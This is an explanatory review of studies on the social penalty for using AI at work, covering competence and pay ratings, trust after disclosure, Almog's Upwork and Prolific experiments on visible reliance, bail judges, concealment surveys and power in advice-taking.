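In *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), reviewers' ratings of the competence of the code's author fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, but their ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the penalty for using AI reflects more than doubt about the AI's accuracy, since the reviewers could judge the code for themselves.

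The penalty was 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male ones. Çıtak's figures therefore show a smaller drop for men, although Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men who use AI keep their competence rating. Reviewers credited women with 35 percent of the AI-assisted work and men with 40 percent. That difference did not account for the gap in competence ratings, so the discounting inference alone does not seem to explain the women's larger penalty.

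The reviewer's own use of AI made an even larger difference. Engineers who had not adopted AI rated authors 0.90 points lower for using it, while those who had adopted it did not rate them significantly lower. Men who had not adopted AI rated women 1.79 points lower for using it.

Acar and colleagues write that the penalty was also more severe for older workers, but in Çıtak's account the experiment varied the author's gender, not age. The age difference comes from a separate survey, which asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. On a seven-point scale, engineers aged 32 or over averaged 1.96 and younger ones 1.77. Older engineers therefore expected a slightly larger penalty, but the survey did not measure whether they received one.

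Other evidence on gender is mixed. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with identical AI-assisted CVs in which the woman's CV was twice as likely as the man's to raise doubts about competence. One participant doubted that "Emily" had the skills for the job if she could not write her own CV, while another thought "James" had just needed some help. Reif and colleagues found no difference by gender. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which asked members of the public to rate doctors, also found none. Women may face a larger penalty in fields where people already question their competence, as some do in software engineering.

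### Doctors who consult a computer

Doctors faced a similar penalty long before ChatGPT. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments on programs that help doctors make diagnoses. In two, students imagined being patients with a possible ankle fracture or blood clot. The other two tested 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room and 131 medical students. In every experiment, participants gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no program. Telling them that a prestigious medical centre had developed the program did not remove the penalty. The medical students rated the unaided doctor above one who followed the program's advice and above those who overruled it.

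In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients dislike computer advice in particular or think less of any doctor who needs advice. They compared an unaided doctor with one who used a computer and one who consulted an expert colleague. People rated the unaided doctor significantly above the one who used a computer, but not significantly above the one who asked a colleague. The extra penalty for using a machine therefore predates generative AI, and Reif and colleagues found much the same for office workers more than a decade later.

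A British experiment seems to show the opposite. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consults an "NHS-approved computer program", which recommends a test to rule out a serious disease. When the test was non-invasive, participants were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 100-point scale, if the doctor followed the recommendation, and they were more willing to recommend that doctor to a relative. Only about 6 percent said at first that doctors should never use such programs.

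But every doctor in this experiment consulted the program, so there was no unaided doctor for comparison. The result shows that patients dislike a doctor who asks for advice and then ignores it, which is compatible with Arkes and colleagues' finding that a doctor loses standing by asking at all.

Nurek and Kostopoulou also review experiments by Pezzo and Pezzo that closely fit the discounting inference, since readers attributed part of a doctor's success or failure to the program that advised the doctor. When a doctor in a story followed the program's advice and missed the diagnosis, readers judged the doctor less negligent than in a version without the program. They also rated a correct decision lower when the doctor had followed the program's advice than when the story had no program.

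In another of the reviewed studies, Palmeira and Spassova found that people preferred an expert who uses a decision aid to one who works alone. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of a penalty, but people may have been judging the quality of the decision rather than the expert's talent. A patient can want the doctor to use a program and still believe that a doctor who does not need one is more skilled.

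Many clinicians seem to hold both views. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician on seven-point scales, except for the overall healthcare experience, which they rated out of five:

| Rating | No AI | AI as main tool | AI as a check |
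|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.99 |
| Overall competence | 5.99 | 3.71 | 4.94 |
| Healthcare experience | 4.48 | 3.08 | 3.72 |

Clinicians' ratings of a physician's skill dropped by about 1.5 standard deviations when the physician relied mainly on AI, roughly five times the penalty in the code experiment. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI's usefulness for making accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, and that of a version customised for their institution at 4.96.

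This contrast is weaker evidence for a pure status effect than it appears. A rating of 4.30 is only just above the middle of the scale, so many of the clinicians must have had doubts about the technology. Some may have marked the physician down for poor clinical judgment in letting a tool of uncertain quality make the main decision. The participants were also volunteers from one health system, recruited through a mailing list of about 4,000 people.

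Using AI only as a check restored about 56 percent of the lost rating for clinical skill. The discounting inference predicts this kind of improvement, because observers can credit the physician with a decision made before consulting the AI. But Yang and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may find it harder to consider alternatives. The clinicians may have preferred the physician who used AI as a check partly because that is a safer way to work.

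The general public imposes a smaller penalty. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor that either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, average competence ratings were 3.85 with no mention of AI, 3.71 for administrative use, 3.66 for diagnosis and 3.58 for treatment. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32 when the advertisement mentioned AI.

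The result for administrative use is the hardest to defend as a reasonable inference, because a doctor who uses AI for paperwork still does all the medical work. People may have taken the mention of AI as a sign of what the doctor is like in general. They may also have worried about their data or about spending less time with the doctor, but those worries would explain their reluctance to book better than they explain the lower competence ratings.

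### Pay and trust

A worker who uses AI can lose money as well as respect. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In the first, 303 people imagined running a small business that usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. They imagined hiring a new designer, who expected an advertisement to take about an hour. Participants offered an average of $47, but only $33 if the designer had asked for and received their permission to use AI.

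Later studies found similar pay cuts for freelancers and salaried staff. Participants who imagined having worked with the same designer for four years still offered less when the designer used AI ($40, compared with $53 without it). People also cut pay in the last two studies, which involved real gig workers and real money.

In two of the studies, participants cut pay because they thought AI users deserved less credit for the work. This effect was weaker when an employment contract made a pay cut less acceptable. However, people can give someone less credit for a piece of work without judging them less competent. A client can think a designer is as talented as before and still refuse to pay full price for something that software partly made. The pay studies therefore show that using AI can reduce workers' pay, but not that lower status explains the whole reduction.

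Damage to a person's prospects at work is closer to a loss of status. In an experiment by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, 961 US knowledge workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for high-visibility projects if the colleague had disclosed using AI, although the work was identical. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people also give less help to coworkers who work with AI, because they see those coworkers as dependent on it. Freelancers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) marked each other down for using AI even when they could see how accurate each person had been.

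Most of these penalties require someone to know about the AI, so people who disclose their use expose themselves to them. For *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on disclosure. In all of them, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

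Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a way of working as proper. The loss was smaller among people who considered AI accurate and liked technology in general, but it did not disappear. Doubt about accuracy therefore seems to explain only part of it.

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. This differs a little from Yang and colleagues' result, in which using AI as a check recovered about half of the loss. The order of work may matter, since Yang's physician made the decision before using AI, while a reviewer comes in after the AI has produced its output. The two studies also measured different things, since Yang and colleagues asked about skill and Schilke and Reimann asked about trust.

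Keeping quiet about AI use is risky too. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. Someone who expects colleagues to find out is better off telling them, even though that also lowers trust.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Most of this evidence comes from people's first impressions of strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person. The inference described above suggests the same, since someone who has watched a colleague solve hard problems for years should learn little about that colleague's ability from one use of AI. Kim and colleagues found that familiarity did not protect AI users' pay, but their participants only imagined having worked with the person for four years. Short descriptions also make AI use stand out, because participants have little other information to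 judge by.

Much of the evidence is also fairly old by AI standards. Yang and colleagues surveyed their clinicians in August and September 2024, and Reis, Reis and Kunde collected their data in January 2025. There are reasons to expect the penalty to be smaller now. In both the hiring task and the code experiment, people who used AI themselves did not penalise others for using it, and more people use it now. As AI use spreads among skilled people, it also becomes weaker evidence of a lack of skill.

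The newer study of doctors still found a penalty. In November 2025, Reis and colleagues showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for family doctors who either used AI or never used it. Participants rated the AI users as less competent and less warm, and were less willing to book with them or follow their treatment plans. Rated competence was roughly 0.5 standard deviations lower for the AI users, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 lower for diagnosis and treatment in the January study.

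That increase may be due to a change in design. In the January study, the comparison advertisement did not mention AI, while in November it said that the doctor never used AI. Some people may have thought better of the doctor for that promise, which would widen the gap even if their opinion of AI users had not changed. The two studies show that the penalty still existed in late 2025, but not whether it had grown or shrunk.

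It is also unclear whether using AI makes people more lenient. Those who already think well of AI are more likely to adopt it, and people who start using it because their employer requires it may remain as critical as before. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In the November study, the penalty was larger among participants under 45, although Reis and colleagues had not planned that analysis. They suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limitations.

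Repeating the code experiment with the same code and rating scale would be a better test. The original experiment has separate results for reviewers who use AI and those who do not, so a repeat could show whether a smaller average penalty came from changed attitudes or only from a larger share of reviewers using AI.

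## What people do when their reliance on AI is visible

People who expect to lose standing for using AI can follow less of its advice, or follow it without telling anyone. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, by David Almog of Northwestern University, measures what users do, whereas experiments in which people rate an imaginary AI user measure only what observers think. Everyone in Almog's main experiment received recommendations from the same AI and the same information about its accuracy. Almog varied what an evaluator would learn about each person, above all how often they had followed the AI.

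### When to switch to the AI's answer

Almog first works out when a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer. The worker labels an image, sees the AI's label and, if the two differ, can keep the first answer or switch. Let p be the worker's confidence, meaning the probability that their own answer is right, and let κ be the probability that the AI's is. Switching changes the chance of a correct answer by κ − p, so the worker should switch whenever p ≤ κ.

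Now suppose an evaluator also sees how often the worker switches, and marks the worker down for it. The size of this penalty, measured in units of accuracy, is

λ = score lost per extra point of reliance / score gained per extra point of accuracy

Switching still gains κ − p but now costs λ, so the worker switches only when

p ≤ κ − λ

If an AI is right 85 percent of the time and λ is 0.36, the penalty that workers in the experiment imposed on one another, the confidence above which a worker rejects the AI's advice falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60 percent sure of an answer therefore rejects the advice. This lowers the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points but avoids a penalty equivalent to 36 points.

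This example is only illustrative. When the worker and the AI give the same label, that label is usually right, so the AI is less accurate on the images where they disagree. In the experiment, the workers and the AI disagreed in 47 percent of rounds. If the AI was right every time they agreed, it was right in only about 68 percent of the disagreements. With κ at 0.68, the cutoff is 0.32. The worker who is 60 percent sure still rejects the better answer, but gives up 8 points of accuracy instead of 25.

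Rewarding reliance also lowers accuracy. If a manager likes to see people use the AI, λ is negative and the cutoff rises above κ. With a λ of −0.10 and an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, the cutoff is 0.95, so a worker who is 90 percent sure of their own answer gives it up for one that is less likely to be right. Accuracy is highest when λ is zero, so praising people for using AI improves their decisions only to the extent that it cancels an existing penalty.

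In this model, a small penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, because workers first give up the advice they need least. Suppose the AI disagrees with the worker in half of all rounds, and the worker's confidence in those rounds is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.85, a penalty λ of 0.10 lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. A λ of 0.36 cuts reliance from 42.5 to 24.5 percent of rounds but lowers accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. The losses are this small only if workers can tell which advice they need least.

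### Freelancers competing for a second job

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. All had experience on the platform in fields such as data annotation. Almog paid each of them $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear", "clock" and "oven". After each choice they saw the AI's label and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told them that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, that it might do well on images people find hard, and that it sometimes missed easy ones.

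The larger prize was a second job at double the pay, which Almog promised to 30 percent of the workers. A human resources specialist would score every worker, and these scores would guide the choice. Chance assigned each worker to one of three groups:

- Private: the specialist would see only the worker's final accuracy.
- Public: the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.
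- Public with reassurance: the specialist would see the same two figures, and had also heard that all the candidates had a solid record on Upwork.

The instructions gave participants little reason to worry about their image. Almog told all three groups that the specialist would score them on their likely accuracy in another session of the same task with the same AI. Almog also fixed the share of workers who would return, which gave people less reason to fear that using the AI would reduce the amount of work available.

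Workers still relied on the AI less when the specialist could see their reliance. They switched to its answer in 30.5 percent of rounds in the private group and 26.2 percent in the two public groups combined. Their final accuracy was 79.1 percent in the private group and 76.4 percent in the public groups. Over 50 images, these differences amount to about two fewer switches and one to two more mistakes per worker in the public groups. The share of workers who were more accurate than the AI alone was also lower in the public groups, at 18.5 percent compared with 24.7 percent in the private group.

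The drop in reliance was steady across the 50 rounds, and Almog found no sign that it depended on gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform. Its size is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 7 points.

### Which advice the workers gave up

Workers could rely less on an AI without becoming less accurate, either by putting more effort into their first answers or by rejecting only its bad recommendations. Workers in the public groups spent about two seconds (10 percent) longer on each first answer, but those answers were not significantly more accurate.

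The public groups were no better at choosing which advice to take. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had rejected a random 14 percent of the recommendations it accepted. Its average accuracy gain from the AI would have fallen from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the public groups' actual gain of 20.3.

Accuracy fell by more than the threshold rule predicts. Under the rule, workers reject a recommendation only when doing so lowers their expected accuracy by λ or less. In the experiment, reliance fell by 4.3 points and accuracy by 2.7, so workers lost about 0.6 of a correct answer for each recommendation they gave up. That is well above 0.36, the penalty their peers imposed. The workers may have expected a much harsher penalty, but the close match with random rejection suggests that they had trouble telling their good answers from their bad ones and so could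 not reject only the advice they did not need.

### What the workers were afraid of

Compared with the private group, reliance on AI fell by 4.6 points in the group that received the reassurance and by 4.0 points in the group that did not. Almog had expected the reassurance to help, because workers who fear that relying on AI will make them look unskilled should worry less when the evaluator already knows they are good. The workers spent longer on the screen with the extra message, so they had probably read it. In a later questionnaire, many said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations and that they had used less AI to try to meet those expectations.

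A good reputation may still help despite this result. One sentence to a stranger is a weak substitute for years of working together, and the comparison between the two groups is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose part of their public feedback, which future employers on Upwork could see. They could choose to be described as hardworking, highly skilled, or confident in their own judgment. Workers in the public groups also learned that the feedback would state whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

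| Trait chosen | Private group | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share choosing confidence more than doubled, which suggests that workers feared heavy reliance would make them look unsure of themselves. But Almog had reminded the public groups that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the sentence they chose could help. The reminder did not mention confidence, so it cannot easily explain why more workers chose it, but it may have made the worry seem more serious. Effort also remained the most popular choice in every group.

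The workers' fears were realistic, at least about how other workers would judge them. Almog asked 93 rehired workers to score 20 real profiles from 0 to 100. Each profile showed another worker's accuracy and reliance on AI. An evaluator's pay depended partly on their partner's accuracy in the second job, and a higher score made a worker more likely to become that partner. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more adopted recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

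Of the 93 evaluators, 70 gave scores that clearly varied with reliance on AI, and 69 of those 70 penalised it. All the evaluators came from the public groups, so they knew what it was like to have someone watch their AI use, but they had also read the reminder about employers' concerns.

A penalty could still be reasonable if heavy reliance predicted worse results among workers with the same past accuracy. That seems unlikely in this task, because no worker alone was more accurate than the AI, and the workers who relied on it less because someone was watching did worse.

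### Embarrassment without money at stake

The freelancers had money to gain from a good impression. Almog (2025) removed that motive in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. In this experiment, 220 Americans recruited through the research website Prolific did the same labelling task for $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

Everyone then had to join a one- to two-minute video call to hear whether they had won. Half knew from the start that the caller would also review how often they had used the AI and compare it with the average. The caller, Almog, read from a script and knew participants only by an identification number. Almog's opinion of them could not affect their pay.

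People in the group expecting a review used the AI's answer less and made more mistakes. The results are close to those on Upwork:

| | Upwork, private | Upwork, visible | Prolific, private | Prolific, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| AI reliance, all rounds | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| AI reliance when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
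| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

In the Prolific experiment, 42 of the 110 people expecting a review said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 others. Fewer of those expecting a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38, compared with 55). Some of them apparently knew they were turning down useful advice.

Almog calculates that when people rejected recommendations because of the review, the answers they kept were right only about 25 percent of the time. This assumes the AI was right in 85 percent of those cases. The AI was probably right less often when people disagreed with it, and if so, the answers they kept were right even less than 25 percent of the time.

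In this experiment, expecting a review reduced AI use by 9.6 points more among participants from ethnic minorities than among white participants, whose use hardly changed. This result needs more evidence, because Almog presents the analysis as exploratory and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference.

The two experiments also give a rough idea of how image concern compares with other reasons for rejecting advice. Anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right about 85 percent of the time. The Upwork workers fell 5.9 percentage points short of that when only their accuracy was visible, and 8.6 points short when their reliance was visible too. Making reliance visible accounts for about a third of the larger shortfall on Upwork and about 40 percent on Prolific. The rest has other causes, such as overconfidence and perhaps self-image.

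### How far a four-point effect generalises

Almog argues in *Barriers to AI Adoption* that the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces. The workers knew that the specialist had been told to consider only accuracy. Most managers also judge people on vaguer qualities, such as initiative or promise, so their workers have more reason to fear that heavy use of AI will count against them. People care more about the opinion of a colleague they'll see every day than about that of a stranger. And people don't take much pride in labelling blurred pictures.

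Another reason to expect larger effects elsewhere is that λ, the penalty for reliance divided by the reward for accuracy, grows when observers have trouble seeing who was right. The specialist saw each worker's exact accuracy. A committee that approves a ten-year investment can see at once who deferred to the AI, but may not learn for years whether the decision was good. If observers gave half as much credit for accuracy and penalized reliance as much as before, λ would rise from 0.36 to 0.72. With an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, the cutoff would fall to 0.13, and workers would reject nearly all advice that contradicted them.

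There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The specialist knew only two numbers about each worker, and one was reliance, which made it unusually prominent. Colleagues usually know much more about each other. The instructions also drew attention to the measure before the work began, which some freelancers may have taken as a hint that the client wanted independent labels, regardless of what it said about accuracy. In workplaces where people feel pressure to display their AI use, the effect could reverse.

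It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. In both experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation, so each time they adopted it, they were recorded changing their minds. Neither experiment included a group that received the same advice from a person. Workers could just as easily want to seem confident in their own judgment if they kept deferring to a colleague. Experiments with raters suggest that people judge AI help more harshly than human help, but nobody has shown that this difference changes how much advice people accept.

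People's reliance on advice may be visible more often when the advice comes from AI than when it comes from a person. Almog points out that AI recommendations leave a lasting record that is easy to audit, while nobody can easily reconstruct who took whose advice in a meeting. For example, a hospital can count how often each radiologist departs from the software's recommendations, but not how often they depart from advice a colleague gave them in the corridor.

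The size of the effect should also depend on how accurate the AI is. The AI in these experiments was right 85 percent of the time, and many current systems do far better at their tasks. If accuracy (κ) were 0.99 and the penalty (λ) stayed at 0.36, the cutoff would be 0.63, so people would follow the advice more often but still reject it when they felt fairly sure. But the penalty might change too, because once everyone knows that a system is nearly always right, overriding it may look worse than following it.

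The two experiments are good evidence that visibility alone can reduce reliance on AI, and that the people affected become less accurate. They are a poor guide to how much reliance will fall among doctors or civil servants, because the figure of about 4 points comes from one task, one AI and one order of events, and both experiments recruited Americans who do short online jobs.

### Judges before an election

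*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by Angelova and colleagues, examines whether the scrutiny that comes with an election changes how bail judges use an algorithm's recommendations. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges faced re-election in 2017. The paper compares how their decisions changed around the election with how the other 38 judges' decisions changed over the same months.

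The algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent of cases, and judges released the defendant anyway in about two thirds of those cases. Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the advice to detain, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, which suggests that most of the additional people detained would not have missed court or committed crimes.

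Visibility therefore seems to have increased reliance here, the opposite of what happened on Upwork. But the election changed several things at once. More people were watching, the judges could lose their jobs, and voters may punish a judge much more for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining a harmless person. The judicial data can't separate these effects, whereas the Upwork experiment varied what the evaluator could see while keeping the prize and the criterion the same.

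The judges may have been responding to the coming election rather than to the algorithm. Prison Legal News' *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections* describes a study of 22,095 American sentences from the 1990s, in which judges imposed longer sentences shortly before their elections. A judge who becomes harsher before an election will detain more high-risk defendants with or without a recommendation, and in the data this looks the same as following more advice to detain.

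Judges may also use the algorithm to deflect criticism of their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly because they faced public scrutiny. Protection from criticism may also explain why lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in Albright's study.

In the threshold rule, λ is negative when agreeing with the algorithm protects the judge. Its value can also depend on what the algorithm recommends. Before an election, following advice to detain a defendant may protect a judge, while following advice to release the same defendant would be risky. A single figure for the effect of scrutiny on reliance would hide this difference.

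### Hiding AI use

The freelancers on Upwork could not hide their reliance on AI, because the website recorded every switch. A person who uses a chatbot on their own phone can follow its advice and be more accurate without losing status, as long as nobody finds out. When AI use is easy to hide, people who worry about their image may keep it secret rather than make worse decisions.

Hiding AI use is risky, because trust falls further when a third party reveals it than when people admit it. If people lose twice as much standing through exposure as through disclosure, those who hide their use still lose less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. Many office workers would probably put their own chance well below that.

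The Upwork experiment provides some direct evidence that some workers want to hide their reliance on AI. Northwestern's ethics committee worried that feedback revealing workers' AI use could harm them, so Almog asked the public groups whether they wanted that information left in. About 30 percent asked for its removal, and Almog then left it out for everyone. Roughly 70 percent did not object, even after reading that heavy reliance might concern employers.

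Most other evidence comes from surveys, but people who hide their AI use from colleagues may hide it from a survey too. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tried to get around this with indirect questioning, asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. The idea is that people will attribute to others what they don't want to admit about themselves.

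The students reported AI use 30 percentage points higher among their peers than for themselves. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students do not want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work. But as KQED points out, the students may also have overestimated their peers' use. The gap could reflect underreporting, overestimation or both, so it does not measure how many students lied. Comparing the answers with usage records would settle this, but such records are rarely available for surveys.

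The same method might give the opposite result in an office. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agrees with the interviewer that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it. Methods for reducing dishonest answers can also backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods.

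Surveys of workers give very different figures for how many people hide their AI use:

- Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 48.8 percent of workers in a survey by the software company WalkMe had hidden their AI use to avoid judgment. According to SAP (2025), WalkMe's owner, the survey covered 1,000 US adults who use AI on the job.
- HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* describes a poll of more than 1,500 British workers. A third did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, and about a quarter thought that co-workers would question their ability if they admitted it.
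- Staunstrup (2026), in *AI-skam*, reports that 21 percent of Swedish workers had felt shame about using AI at work. The article also cites a survey in which 81 percent of British and 57 percent of American workers were reluctant to tell their manager.
- Atlassian, which surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers in April and May 2026, found that nearly 80 percent said they were entirely open about their AI use with managers and peers.

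These figures measure different things. Someone who hid their AI use once last year would count toward WalkMe's 48.8 percent, but could truthfully tell Atlassian that they are now open about it. People who are reluctant to tell a manager about their AI use, or who have never discussed AI with one, may not be hiding anything. All the surveys rely on self-reports, and people like to say they are open. Several of the sponsors also sell software or services that they present as part of the solution.

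The best evidence of a trend comes from questions that WalkMe asked in two surveys a year apart. The second survey, in June 2026, covered 2,037 US workers who use AI. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that the share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 to 32.5 percent. The stigma may be weakening. But people also pass off AI work as their own to get more credit, and they may do so less now because their colleagues assume that AI was involved.

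Workers also have reasons to hide their AI use that have little to do with respect. The largest recent survey is Deloitte's study of 25,000 UK workers, introduced in the firm's blog post *South West Gen AI Survey 2026 Deloitte* (Williams, 2026). *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, and that 63 percent worried their manager might think AI could do their job.

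People who are breaking a rule or fear being replaced have good reason to hide their AI use, even among people who think no less of AI users. Claims Journal also reports that Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member who broke the force's rules on AI by using personal accounts to get round blocked sites. In the Swedish survey, uncertainty about whether AI was allowed was a more common reason for shame (21 percent) than discomfort at colleagues knowing (16 percent). The most common reason was using AI for creative tasks (26 percent).

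Some workers hide that they avoid AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26 percent of US workers said they had avoided or refused AI at work without telling their manager or team. Pride was the most common reason for limiting AI use, at 39 percent, ahead of distrust of its accuracy at 33 percent. The survey comes from a website that makes online calculators, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But workers who avoid AI out of pride and hide it are more likely protecting their opinion of themselves than their standing with a manager who wants them to use AI, and making AI use private would not change that.

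## The rank of the person advised and of the adviser

Almog's freelancers all did the same job at the same rank. In most organisations, people who receive advice differ in rank, and so do those who give it. A minister and a junior analyst may read the same AI forecast, but the minister has more status to lose by deferring to it, though perhaps also enough to change their mind and remain respected. The adviser's rank matters too, since people may accept advice from a famous professor that they would reject from a student.

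### Power and advice-taking

The best evidence on the rank of the person advised concerns power rather than status. See and colleagues ran four studies of how power affects advice-taking. In the first, 208 people about to start a business degree rated how much say they had at work over matters such as pay and hiring. About four colleagues per person, none of them a boss or direct report, rated how open that person was to advice. In the second, 63 undergraduates reported how much power they generally had in their relationships. They then estimated tuition fees at seven American universities, saw another student's estimates and could revise their own.

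In both studies, people who reported more power took less advice. But neither study shows that power was the cause, so the other two studies varied how powerful people felt by having some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them.

In the third study, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Those who had written about having power gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for a control group who had listed recent meals. Before they saw the advice, those who wrote about having power and those who wrote about lacking it were about equally accurate. The advice was the correct value rounded to the nearest dollar, so everyone who discounted it lost accuracy.

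The fourth study repeated the tuition task with 126 students and used real answers from earlier participants as advice. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 in the low-power group. The high-power group's final estimates were off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

A comparison with simple averaging gives a clearer result. If students had averaged every estimate with the advice, they would have missed by $8,473 in the high-power group and $8,250 in the low-power group. The high-power group actually missed by $1,542 more and the low-power group by $498 more, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013). The study is therefore better evidence that feeling powerful leads people to make poorer use of advice than that it makes them less accurate overall.

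Psychologists have used writing tasks like these to study many effects of power, but there are some doubts about the method. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, records a failed attempt to repeat the well-known finding that power makes people worse at taking others' perspectives. Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants. In an online study of 1,632 people, *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* found that participants were more likely to know the hypothesis after a writing-style prompt than after being given actual control over resources.

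The survey of working professionals avoids this problem, but its result is weak. The simple correlation between power and advice-taking was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. A significant relationship appeared only after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had worked together, and how good a leader they thought the professional was.

### Overconfidence or a status cost

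See and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to confidence. People who feel powerful are surer of their own answers, so they see less need for anyone else's. The table shows how strongly power predicted advice-taking in each study, before and after the researchers accounted for confidence. A figure of −0.32 means that people one standard deviation higher in power took about 0.32 standard deviations less advice.

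| Study | Effect of power | Effect after accounting for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals rated by colleagues | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Undergraduates, tuition fees | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Adults, jars of coins | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Students, tuition fees | −0.21 | −0.11 |

Confidence therefore accounts for roughly an eighth to a half of the effect, and other causes may explain the rest. These shares are imprecise because the samples were small and people's ratings of their own confidence are inexact.

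A status cost is unlikely to explain the results of three of the four studies. Participants revised their estimates at a computer, the adviser was absent and no colleague would see the result, so they had little reason to worry about anyone else's opinion. They may still have been protecting their self-image.

The survey, by contrast, concerned people's behaviour in front of their real coworkers. See and colleagues suggest that people in powerful jobs may believe they are supposed to look confident and that taking advice is a sign of weakness. Anyone who believes this expects to lose status by taking advice. The coworkers' ratings suggest that the belief is often wrong, since people rated as more open to advice also tended to be rated as better leaders, with a correlation of 0.57. But the same coworkers gave both ratings, and they may have rated people they liked highly on everything.

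The threshold rule from the Upwork experiment gives a way to separate the two explanations. It compares people's confidence with the AI's accuracy minus the penalty for visible reliance. Power could raise people's confidence, the penalty or both.

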